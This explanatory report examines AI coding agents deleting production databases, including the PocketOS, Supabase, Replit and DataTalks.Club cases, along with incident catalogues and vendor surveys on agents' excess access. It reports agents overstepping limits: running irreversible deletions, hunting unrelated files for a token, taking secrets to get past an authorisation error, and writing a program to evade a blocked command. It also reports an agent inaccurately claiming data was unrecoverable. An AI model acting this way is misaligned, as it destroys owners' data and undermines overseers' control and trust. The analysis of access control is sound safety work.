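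Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, because most of its users were scripts written to have commands run as soon as they were sent. Crane complained that nothing stopped an authenticated request from deleting his data, which was true of the API. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay there.

Crane mistakenly thought the backups had been deleted, but this wasn't his fault. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Abdelwahab concedes that the old dashboard interface made them look unavailable. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still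 couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Railway could recover the data because it also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April and that the data came back apparently in full. As at DataTalks.Club, the provider held a copy that the agent's credential couldn't access. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, and it has promised to show each token's scope more clearly when customers create it.

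Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. This charge is hard to assess because Crane doesn't say whether his team had set the agent to ask before it ran commands. He accepts that he stored the token where the agent could find it, but says he never would have if he had known what the token could do. Tom's Hardware found no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

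### A Supabase database, July 2026

In late July 2026 a developer complained on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped an entire database within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July and reproduces the start of the post, in which the developer describes trying Claude Code after hearing a lot about it. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, written for a Russian security news site.

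The developer was reworking comparison pages on a personal website and connected the agent directly to the site's live database, which was hosted on Supabase. The agent had permission to explore the code, run commands and repair the database's structure and contents on its own. In this case, the developer deliberately granted the access that made the damage possible.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure, called migrations. Prisma keeps a history of these migrations, and its "migrate diff" command can compare that history with another version of the structure. To do so, it empties a scratch database, called a shadow database, and replays the history there. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live one.

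Madden explains why the mistake is easy to make. Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so the user has to supply an address. Prisma then wipes the database at that address without a confirmation prompt. Its documentation warns against entering the main database's address there, but the version involved evidently didn't prevent it.

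The command reset all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables vanished completely because the migration history was out of date and didn't include them. Backups covered part of the loss, and the developer could restore most of the rest from other sources. The only source for this account is one pseudonymous developer, though Prisma acknowledges the mechanism.

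Approval prompts would have been a weak defence here, because a command whose name means "compare" looks harmless and a reviewer would have had to notice the live database's address in one of its settings. A read-only connection would have been much stronger, because Prisma couldn't have emptied the tables through it. But it would also have prevented the agent from repairing the structure, as the developer wanted. It would have been safer to let the agent make its repairs on a copy. Antipov recommends separate test databases and read-only access by default, with a person's confirmation for anything that changes structure or deletes data.

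The developer blamed the model and complained that older, weaker ones had never done this. *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that Google's coding tool Antigravity was running Gemini 3.1 Pro when it wiped an entire Supabase database while trying to fix an administrator's login. If both reports are true, the problem isn't limited to one company's model, which makes the developer's explanation less convincing.

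### What the agents wrote afterwards

Several of these agents apologized, and the press quoted the apologies at length. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". When Crane asked his agent to explain itself, it listed the principles it had violated, and he presented the list as a confession, with the agent "on the record".

A language model produces this kind of text the way it produces any other, by continuing the conversation. If the conversation contains a deleted database and an angry question, a contrite answer is likely to follow. Parts of the answer can still be useful, because an investigator can check the logs for which command ran and the prompt for which rules the agent had. But the answer isn't evidence of a motive, because the reasons it gives may not match the process that led to the command.

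In the PocketOS text, the agent quotes a rule against destructive commands, which Crane says matches Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The quoted rule is about git, the program that tracks versions of code, and doesn't mention storage volumes or Railway. Read literally, the agent may not have broken it, although it admits to doing so. The agent also says it made the deletion because it guessed that only staging would be affected. That may be true and fits the events, but so do other explanations. Business Today remarked that the agent's analysis wasn't a hallucination, but nobody could know that from reading it.

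Replit's agent shows the practical danger of trusting such text. It said just as confidently that the data could not be recovered, which was wrong, as it said that it was at fault. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged it.

The message in the Supabase case was more useful. According to Antipov, the agent interrupted its work, wrote that it had to check for damage, and told the developer that the database was gone. The developer could confirm this at once by looking at the tables. The message's wording implied that the model felt responsible, but we can't tell from the message whether it did.

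### Agent error or access-control error?

Amazon argues that the Cost Explorer outage could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". In one sense this is true of all five cases, because the systems checked the credential and not who was using it. But it doesn't follow that a person or script with the same credential would have done the same damage.

The agents' choices explain much of what happened in the PocketOS and Grigorev cases. If PocketOS had given the same token to a script that managed its domains, the token would have let the script delete the production volume, but the script would never have done so, because a script does only what its author wrote. A developer who ran into the mismatched credential might also have made a mistake, but would have been less likely to search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete storage. Grigorev knew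 what his production state file was for, and says he wouldn't have combined it with that command.

They matter less in the Supabase case, because a tired developer could easily paste the wrong address into Prisma's settings, a mistake that Prisma's documentation warned about. Nobody outside Amazon can say how much they matter in the Kiro case. An engineer who knew that customers were using the system might have chosen a slower repair or made the same decision.

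Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Its statement didn't include the number of mistakes per change for agents or for people, which it would need to make this a strong point. The five cases can't be used to compare these rates either, because they include only failures.

Madden calls these losses tool failures and blames neither the agent nor, for the most part, its owner. He argues that database tools have long relied on the operator to be careful and left that person to deal with the consequences of any mistake. When a warning stops an automated command, the error message often names the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that drops the shadow database and the reset command, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but it fits Railway's instant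 deletion and Prisma's silent wipe well. However, an earlier version of Prisma already refuses to run its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents, which implies that the company considers agents riskier than people. Madden also admits that no tool can restrain a process that holds the database's credentials and opens its own connection.

Narrower access would have prevented the losses at Replit and PocketOS without hindering either task, since neither required any power over production data. It would also have protected DataTalks.Club, though the owner would have had to run a second AWS account or set up a role confined to the new site. The Supabase and Kiro cases are harder because people had asked an agent to change a live system, and a credential that can restructure a table can usually empty it as well. Permissions can't fully separate wanted changes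 from unwanted ones there, so the owner has to rely on a practice copy, a second person's approval or a delay before deletions become final.

Amazon is therefore right that the role was at fault and that its engineers could fix it without knowing how Kiro makes decisions, but it goes too far in treating this as proof that the agent's decision didn't matter. Railway deserves credit for recovering the data and for admitting that its design steered customers towards broad tokens, but its statement that "the right scope existed" is doubtful for a token meant only for domains. Crane is right that enforcement belongs in the token system and the deletion code, not in a system prompt, though his own readable token also contributed to the deletion.

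Grigorev blames himself, but he would fix the process that let the agent reach production. He doubts that blocking particular commands is enough. He told Rootly about a post he had seen in which an agent, barred from using one deletion command, wrote a small program that did the same thing. For serious work, he would isolate the agent so that it could reach only the development environment, even if it tried to destroy production.

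The table compares the agents' access in the five cases. In at least three, the agent had more access to production data than its task required.

| Case | How the agent got its access | What the access covered | Did the task need it? | Narrower access that would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Platform default | The app's only database | No; the owner had ordered a freeze | A separate development database |
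| AWS Cost Explorer | Inherited from an engineer | Enough to delete an environment; full scope unknown | Possibly; engineers had allowed some changes | Unclear |
| DataTalks.Club | Presumably the owner's AWS login | The whole course platform and its automated backups | No; only the new site and the duplicates | A separate account, or a role confined to the new site |
| PocketOS | Token found in an unrelated file | Every operation across the whole Railway account | No; the work was in staging | A token limited to domain operations, which Railway didn't offer |
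| Supabase | Connection supplied by the owner | All 22 tables of the live database | In part; the owner wanted repairs to its structure and contents | A read-only connection, with repairs made on a copy |

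## How many such incidents are known, and what can their number show?

Researchers have published collections of 199 to 695 incidents involving AI agents. The totals differ mostly because the collectors disagree about what an agent is and whether to count attacks that harmed nobody. Deletions of live data are a minority in every collection, and none of the collectors systematically records what an agent's credentials allowed it to do.

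### The catalogues and their rules

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents offline to test what caused them. It starts from a catalogue of incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. An event qualifies if an agent built on a language model used a tool to take an action that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products also qualify, but failures of research prototypes don't.

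The team used AI agents to find reports and to check each one against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. Of 253 incidents, 168 were confirmed as recorded and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. The team then set aside incidents not caused by an agent's decision and those that nobody could reproduce without training a model, which left 199.

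Only 72 of the 199 caused harm in the wild. Another 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated, 28 come from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 come from threat reports about attack campaigns. Data loss is the most common harm among the 72, with 32 cases.

The 32 cases are the closest thing in the ROGUE-AI catalogue to a count of production deletions, but a poor one. The catalogue's examples of real-world harm include an agent that deleted a folder of family photographs and another that deleted more than 200 emails from someone's inbox. Both incidents involved data loss outside production systems. The 32 cases would also presumably exclude an incident like the AWS Cost Explorer outage, where an agent deleted infrastructure but nobody reported lost data.

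*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has a wider scope. It contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, found by searching 17 kinds of source. Each record had to have a web page that the team could retrieve and a quotation from it that establishes the event. The registry also covers autonomous physical machines and vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited.

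The registry separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that harm was possible. The distinction matters a great deal to the total:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
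| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Of the 487 records, 184 involve realised harm. The number relevant here is lower, because 43 of those 184 concern physical machines that don't use generative AI, and in others a person acted on an AI system's output or the system was the target. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, 81 involve realised harm.

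The registry's authors work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed independently.

### Press reports and user complaints

The largest count uses the loosest definition of an agent. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which collect publicly reported harms and controversies involving AI. They kept 695 in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. They count Alexa speakers, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot as agents. In 453 of the 695 incidents, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, unlike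 when an agent works through a task in a cloud account by itself.

One of their categories contains 44 incidents in which authority granted for one purpose extended to another. It includes the Kiro outage, but also a lawsuit over whether Apple's Siri recorded conversations that users hadn't meant it to hear. The category therefore shows that the problem recurs across many kinds of product, but not how often it involves production systems.

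In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used complaints instead of press coverage, starting with 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools. They used three language models to narrow these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Of the 547, 134 involved destructive operations, 100 involved an agent getting around access controls, and 44 involved leaked secrets. An issue could fall into more than one category.

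Many of the destructive operations probably affected code on a developer's own machine. The study's main example is an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session. Other complaints do reveal privileged access:

- A developer asked an agent to patch a live deployment on Cloudflare, a hosting and network company, and told it to add code without modifying any. The agent changed a configuration file anyway and added an incompatible library, and the live system crashed.
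- An agent that was setting up a development dataset on Microsoft's Azure cloud created a database costing $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, after a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.
- An agent that met an authorisation error searched the developer's machine, took secrets from a settings file and used them in a web request.

None of these is very newsworthy. In the Azure case, the agent could create and pay for cloud resources but deleted nothing, so a catalogue built from headlines about deleted databases would miss the case. Complaints are therefore a useful supplement, although each is one user's account and may leave out what the user asked for.

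### What the catalogues record about credentials

The labels in the ROGUE-AI catalogue cover six things: where the agent was working, why its action caused harm, whether there was an attacker, what kind of harm resulted, whether a decision by the agent caused it, and whether reproducing it would require training a model. None covers the agent's credentials. The closest is a cause called "unchecked authority", which applies to 21 of the 72 incidents in the wild. It covers high-impact actions for which a human process would have required confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope.

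That number undercounts agents with excessive access, because the labellers gave each incident only one cause and chose excessive access only if no other cause fitted. They labelled the DataTalks.Club deletion "wrong target", which is reasonable, since the agent ran a command against the wrong platform. But the agent could do so only because its login gave it access to the whole course platform, so excessive access was also a cause.

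The settings in the ROGUE-AI catalogue can mislead readers in a similar way. It lists 67 incidents under coding agents and only 2 under cloud operations, and the DataTalks.Club incident isn't one of the 2. A reader who looked up "cloud operations" to learn how often agents damage cloud accounts would miss one of the best-documented examples.

Kumar and colleagues included a field for the tools an agent could use, but its value is "unknown" for all 487 records. They also found too little information to analyse the agent's authority or whether its action was reversible. For 390 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Al Hasan and Biswas noted visible signs of autonomy, such as whether the agent had write access or ran terminal commands. These signs are more relevant to privileged access, but they would not distinguish write access to a folder from write access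 to a customer database.

The collectors can't do much about this, because the reports they work from usually lack the information. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation, or the tool output just before the harmful action. We know roughly what the credentials covered in the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents only because the owners wrote long accounts and, in PocketOS's case, the hosting company responded.

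### From a count to a rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of access existed somewhere. The PocketOS deletion, for example, proves that an agent working in staging could reach a token with power over production. A catalogue of cases can also reveal mechanisms that nobody had thought to look for. If its entries are accurate, it sets a minimum for the number of incidents.

The same list can't show how common the access is. The number of incidents in a catalogue is the product of three quantities: the number of agents with access, the share of them that cause an incident, and the share of those incidents that become public and reach the cataloguer. Suppose for illustration that all 32 data losses in the ROGUE-AI catalogue involved production. The count would be 32 if 3,200 agents had access, 10% of them caused a loss, and 10% of those losses became public. It would also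 be 32 if 3.2 million agents had access, 0.1% caused a loss, and 1% of the losses became public.

Agents that use their access without trouble produce no reports, so the catalogues can't show how often agents cause incidents. Companies also have little reason to announce an incident if they restore the database from backup before customers notice. Al Hasan and Biswas expect public issues to underrepresent large companies and faults that staff resolve internally. Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report controls that worked.

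The number of reports also depends on who chooses to publish, as does the share that involve realised harm. In the registry, a single security researcher's website was the main source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

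Duplicate reports, by contrast, can inflate the count. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 that described events already on the list. Counting those separately would have raised the total by almost a quarter. Under their merging rules, a campaign against thousands of victims also gets one record, the same as the loss of a single database.

These problems affect trends as well as totals. The ROGUE-AI catalogue lists 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, and those without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. These increases could have occurred even if agents had become several times safer per task, because more people used agents in 2026, and journalists and developers were probably quicker to report a deletion after the Replit story.

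Proportions within a catalogue are just as easy to misread. Bug fixing and system configuration account for more than 65% of the GitHub failures, but if developers mostly ask agents to fix bugs, most failures will happen during bug fixing even if it is no riskier than other work. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the chance of failure per task, because they collected failures and not ordinary sessions. Yet they also write that letting an agent alter a codebase "significantly increases the likelihood of a systemic safety breakdown". This may well be true, but their data don't show it. Dividing the 547 failures by the 16,586 issues doesn't give the chance of failure per task either. The result, 3.3%, is the share of complaints that concerned safety, and people file complaints when something has already gone wrong.

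Calculating an incident rate requires also counting the occasions when no incident occurred. Wang, Alam and colleagues could count these in their experiments. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline as 108 test scenarios with synthetic data, then ran agents based on five current models in each. Depending on the model, the agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. The researchers also built versions without the hazard that the original report blamed. In the hazard-free version of the Replit case, for example, the software's tests used a temporary database instead of the live one. In these versions, the agents caused harm in at most 1% of sessions.

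This is good evidence that the hazards matter, but the rate covers only sessions in which someone has placed a hazard in the agent's path. To get a rate for ordinary work, we would have to multiply it by the share of ordinary sessions that contain such a hazard. At a rate of 25%, one session in 400 would be harmful if one in 100 contained a hazard, and one in 40,000 if one in 10,000 did. Differences between scenarios also explain 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between models, so a team that rebuilt another set of incidents could easily get a different average.

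### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Statisticians can estimate how many cases are missing from a list by comparing it with a second list. The method is called capture-recapture, after its use in counting animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a new catch carry the mark.

Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 are on both. The longer list then contains 20 of the shorter list's 50, or 40%. If the shorter list is a fair sample of all incidents, the longer one should contain about 40% of those too, so the total is about 60 / 0.4 = 150. The two lists contain 90 different incidents, so about 60 are missing from both.

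The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists compiled from the same press coverage break this assumption. Suppose there were 600 incidents and the press covered 150. One compiler finds 60 of the 150, and another, working independently, finds 50. We would expect 20 incidents to be on both lists, since 50 × 60 / 150 = 20. From that overlap, the formula gives a total of 150, which is correct for incidents that reached the press but only a quarter of the true total. The other 450 could not have appeared on either list, so they don't affect the overlap.

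The estimate is too low when both compilers are more likely to find famous incidents, even if every incident has some chance of being found. Suppose there were 300 incidents, of which 50 were famous. One compiler finds 80% of the famous ones and 8% of the rest, for a total of 60. The other finds 70% and 6%, for a total of 50. They have about 29 in common, nearly all famous, and the estimate falls to 103.

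| Invented case | True total | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident is equally easy to find | 150 | 20 | 150 |
| Both lists draw on the press, which covered a quarter of incidents | 600 | 20 | 150 |
| Both lists contain most of the famous incidents and few of the others | 300 | 29 | 103 |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with the word "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC, 16 in the AI Incident Database and 6 in both. The formula gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents, compared with the 30 different incidents on the two lists. With so few matches, this estimate is unstable. One more match would lower it to 46, and one fewer would raise it to 64.

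Both repositories rely on public reports, so the estimate probably leaves out incidents that were never made public. It may also be too high, because the repositories word their titles differently. The AI Incident Database's title for the SaaStr deletion refers to a "Replit agent", while AIAAIC's is "AI coding assistant deletes company database". If the researchers compared only titles containing "agent", they would have missed this match, which would inflate the estimate.

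Missed matches can greatly inflate the estimate. In the same study, the researchers retrieved 979 candidate records from the two repositories, roughly two-thirds of them from AIAAIC, and removed 29 duplicates. From these numbers, the formula gives more than 7,000 incidents of the broad kind the study covers. If the researchers had overlooked another 29 duplicates, the estimate would be half that, so neither figure is reliable.

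The study includes a much better estimate of a narrower quantity, the number of relevant records its search missed. The researchers took a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search hadn't retrieved and found that 23 belonged in the corpus. If the sample was typical, about 230 of the unretrieved records belonged there. This method works because the researchers knew how many records they had left out and could draw from them at random. It can't be used to estimate the number of unreported incidents, because there is no such pool of them to sample.

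### Disputes over whether an agent was responsible

Even a complete set of public reports would contain errors about who did what. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that an unsupervised AI agent had deleted the entire edit of a Swedish television show weeks before release. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. They list it as one of two incidents that conflicted with their sources, and it isn't among the 199.

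An incident blamed on human error may still have involved an agent. Grigorev calls the DataTalks.Club deletion his own fault, but an agent ran the command. Amazon blamed user error for the Cost Explorer outage but accepted that its engineer had been using Kiro. The person's mistake may be giving an agent too much access or approving a bad plan, so excluding every incident that a company attributed to human error would remove some of the clearest evidence about access. Accepting every headline would also distort the count, because some of the events reported did not involve an agent.

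The Kiro case also shows how a disputed claim can come to be recorded as fact. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that the outage was at least the second such disruption in a matter of months. That claim comes from employees, and the study doesn't mention that Amazon disputes it.

Their description of PocketOS has a similar problem. It includes the loss of every backup of the deleted volume, as Crane believed in his first post, but Railway later recovered the data. The mistake makes little difference to a study of how people lose control of agents, but it matters to a study of access because it implies that the agent's token was used to destroy backups that survived.

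Most of these errors come from the timing of reports. The first account of a deletion usually comes from an angry customer or a journalist with unnamed sources, and it attracts the most attention. The company's reply comes later and is also biased, since a company that sells agents would rather blame a badly configured access role than the agent. Outsiders could settle many of these disputes with logs that separated the agent's requests from the user's, but they rarely see them.

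## What do surveys say about how many organisations give agents this access?

At least six surveys published in 2026 asked about agents' access, but none of their headline figures counts agents with privileged access. The surveys suggest that most large organisations use agents and that many agents have more access than they need. A survey could in principle show what share of organisations let agents change production, because it can include organisations whose agents have caused no trouble, whereas a catalogue of incidents covers only agents that failed.

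### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The report, *The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* by Baron (2026), says the respondents' organisations varied in size and location, but does not say how the Alliance recruited the respondents.

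Forty-one percent of respondents said their organisations had agents for infrastructure or IT operations, while 18% said theirs used no agents. Asked which environments agents interact with, 44% chose cloud infrastructure, 35% chose deployment pipelines, and 15% said that agents "are not used in production environments".

The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 85% of organisations use agents in production, a figure it gets by subtracting that 15% from 100%. The figure can be at most 82%, because 18% use no agents at all.

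When asked how often agents receive access originally intended for a human or another system, 19% of the survey's respondents said often, 33% said sometimes, 29% said rarely or never, and 19% were unsure. The press release combines the first two answers into "more than half". That 52% is a share of organisations and indicates little about the share of agents, because an organisation could answer "sometimes" if only one agent in a hundred received such access. When asked separately how their organisations usually determine an agent's access, only 18% said by the agent's own permissions, compared with 23% who said by the permissions of the person making the request.

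In the best-known result, 74% of all respondents agreed that agents "often receive more access than necessary to complete their tasks" (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). Respondents could agree because of what they had read about other companies, without having examined any of their own agents. Excess access isn't unique to agents. In Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), 96% of respondents said that human identities have access far beyond what their roles require. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't show that excess access is worse among humans than agents. But an agent that inherits an engineer's login probably inherits some excess access with it.

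The headline figure in the press release is that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. In the report, 32% said they could do so "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, which would include anyone who could do it fairly clearly. However, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, so at least 37% of respondents must be in both the 68% and the 69%. The headline of ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* refers to workers instead of organisations.

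### Surveys of security leaders

Teleport, which sells identity and access software for infrastructure, hired Eleven Market Research to interview 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone in December 2025. According to Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), the respondents worked at companies with 500 to more than 10,000 employees, and all of them defined, approved or owned security platforms. They were in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

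The interviewers asked how the privileges given to AI systems compare with those a human would get for the same task. Fifty-one percent said the AI had slightly more, and 19% said it had significantly more. The exact wording of the question is uncertain, because *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), a post on Teleport's blog, gives it as "Do AI systems often have more access than humans?" and doesn't mention the task.

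In a less publicised question, Teleport asked how often AI systems make infrastructure changes without human oversight. Forty-three percent of respondents said at least monthly, 12% said never, and 7% didn't know. This question comes closer to measuring privileged access, because an AI system needs permission to change infrastructure. However, the same report also describes the result as AI "affecting" infrastructure, which could mean much less than changing it.

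Akeyless, which sells identity security for agents and other software, commissioned MRA Research to survey 400 IT decision-makers and security practitioners in January and February 2026. All worked at organisations with more than 500 employees in the United States or United Kingdom, with a focus on finance and retail. Akeyless' *The 2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security Report* (2026) says that respondents passed a "multi-phase qualification process", a description that doesn't cover where the candidates came from. Ninety-four percent reported some use of agents, and 84% said their agents could access sensitive data. Only 44% knew where all their agents' credentials were stored.

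Saviynt, which sells software for governing identities, produced the *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026) with the research publisher Cybersecurity Insiders. The report covers 235 chief information security officers (CISOs), chief information officers and other senior leaders at American and British companies with at least 5,000 employees. They answered multiple-choice questions, and the report doesn't explain how they were recruited. Seventy-one percent said AI tools had access to core systems such as Salesforce, which holds customer records, and SAP, which companies use for finance and operations. Only 16% said their organisations governed this access effectively.

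Okta, another identity company, surveyed 306 security executives in six countries with Apprize360 Intelligence and finalised the survey in June 2026. Respondents who weren't CISOs had to confirm that they led security policy or oversaw incident response. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment and 46% that they could centrally control what those agents access. Twenty-one percent said their organisations governed agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions.

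A larger survey, by the security vendor Delinea, explicitly used the word "privileged". It polled more than 2,000 IT decision-makers and found that 59% of organisations lacked a viable alternative to standing privileged access for agents and other non-human identities, according to Security MEA's *90% of Firms Pressure Security Teams to Loosen AI Identity Controls*. Every respondent was already using or piloting AI, so the survey can't show how common agents are. Non-human identities also include the ordinary service accounts that programs have used for decades, and a company could give this answer because of those accounts alone.

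| Survey | Respondents | What the figure measures | Result | Why it isn't a count of privileged agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 228 | Agents interact with cloud infrastructure | 44% | Reading a log may count as interacting |
| Baron | 228 | Agents inherit access at least sometimes | 52% | The inherited access may be minor |
| Teleport | 205 | AI has more access than a human doing the same task | 70% | It compares access without saying what it allows |
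| Teleport | 205 | AI changes infrastructure without oversight at least monthly | 43% | It covers other AI systems as well as agents |
| Akeyless | 400 | Agents can access sensitive data | 84% | The access may be read-only |
| Saviynt | 235 | AI tools have access to core systems | 71% | It includes assistants and read-only tools |
| Okta | 306 | Shared or broad credentials govern agents' access | 21% | The credentials may not cover production |
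| Security MEA, on Delinea | Over 2,000 | No viable alternative to standing privileged access | 59% | It includes ordinary service accounts |

### Production, core systems and administrator rights

Headlines tend to conflate three claims: that an organisation uses agents in production, that its agents reach core systems, and that its agents have administrator rights. For example, a shop's agent might answer customers' questions by searching the live product catalogue through a read-only login. The shop uses an agent in production, and that agent reaches a core system if the catalogue counts as one, but the agent has no administrator rights and can't change a price or delete a product.

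An agent can also have administrator rights without working in production, as PocketOS's agent did while working in staging. A week before the deletion, the company's founder could honestly have said in a survey that he didn't use agents in production. The share of organisations with privileged agents could therefore be higher or lower than the share using agents in production.

All three claims describe organisations, and none gives a number of agents. If 71 of 100 companies say that AI tools reach their core systems, there could be 71 such tools or 71,000. The share also depends heavily on company size, because in a company with 2,000 engineers, one developer running a coding agent in a logged-in terminal is enough to make "yes" the correct answer. The share of large companies where *any* agent has privileged access will therefore approach 100% long before most of their agents have it.

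### Who answers and who pays

Saviynt gives its survey of 235 people a margin of error of ±6.4%, which matches the standard formula. That formula estimates how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, says in its guide *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that the margin applies only if everyone had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Saviynt doesn't say it selected people this way. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes AAPOR's stronger statement that reporting a margin for an opt-in sample "is misleading".

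The larger danger is that companies with agents are more willing to answer surveys about them. If 30% of companies have privileged agents and those companies are three times as likely to take part, they will make up 56% of respondents. Surveying ten times as many companies in the same way would still give 56%, with a smaller and more misleading margin of error.

A survey's overall figures also depend on its mix of countries. In the Okta survey, 48% of respondents named lack of visibility into AI identities as a barrier to security, but 74% of Americans did. Americans made up only 14% of the sample. If they had made up half, and the percentages among Americans and non-Americans had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 59%.

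Most of these samples also exclude small firms. DataTalks.Club and the website that lost its Supabase database each depended on one person, and neither person would have qualified for the Teleport, Akeyless or Saviynt surveys. Such people may be especially likely to give an agent their own login, since they have no security team to object.

Aembit, Teleport, Akeyless, Saviynt, Okta and Delinea sell products that limit or monitor agents' access. The Cloud Security Alliance has published similar surveys for two more identity companies, Strata (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and Oasis Security (Digital IT News, *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released*). In Akeyless' webinar *What the Data Reveals About AI Agent Identity Risk*, the company's speaker says Akeyless does such research because the results inform its "go-to-market and product development".

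This doesn't mean that anyone invented the answers, and a company that sells access controls may know better than most which questions to ask. The sponsors' influence is easier to see in how they summarise the answers:

- Saviynt writes that 86% of organisations "don't enforce" access policies for AI. That figure includes 36% with partial policies and 8% who didn't know. Only 42% said they had no policy in place.
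- In Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), 67% *suspect* that agents have accessed data outside their intended scope. On the company's page for the report, they "say" it has happened.
- Teleport found that 92% of companies have near-term AI initiatives in infrastructure. The subtitle of the press release from Teleport (2026) has 92% "deploying AI".

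Each of these three changes makes the problem look bigger or more settled than it does in the survey answers. Readers can undo the changes because the original categories are available, but they have no way to correct for questions that the surveys didn't include.

A survey by an organisation that doesn't sell access controls would avoid this conflict, but could still have the problem of definitions. In an identity survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 76% of organisations reported growth in non-human identities, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. That category is again much broader than agents.

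### What respondents know and what they count

The accuracy of a survey about access depends on how much respondents know about it. In Baron's report, a third of respondents didn't know how often their organisations replaced agents' credentials. In Delinea's survey, 82% trusted their ability to discover non-human identities that can access production, but fewer than a third validated those identities' activity in real time. They may have had other ways to check, but the survey gives no evidence that their confidence was justified.

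When a survey asks whether any agent can access sensitive data, a "yes" is more reliable than a "no". A respondent needs to know of only one example to say yes truthfully, but has to know about all agents and their access to say no, including agents that developers installed without telling anyone and keys that nobody remembers. Unknown access will therefore tend to make the reported share too low, while self-selection probably makes it too high. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, and correcting for wrong answers requires a separate check of the responses.

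Broad definitions also inflate some of the figures. Saviynt counts copilots and any application based on a language model as AI, so a chat assistant that summarises sales records in Salesforce contributes to the 71%. Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure includes compliance automation, communication between machines, and ChatOps, which means running operations through a chat tool. The most common use in its survey, at 62%, was ChatOps and searching company knowledge, but an assistant that only searches documents can't delete a database.

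### Excess access and incidents

In Teleport's survey, 76% of organisations with "over-privileged" AI had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those with "least privileged" AI. Teleport calls this the survey's most important finding, and Pitts concludes from it that least privilege "can reduce" incident rates by a factor of up to 4.5.

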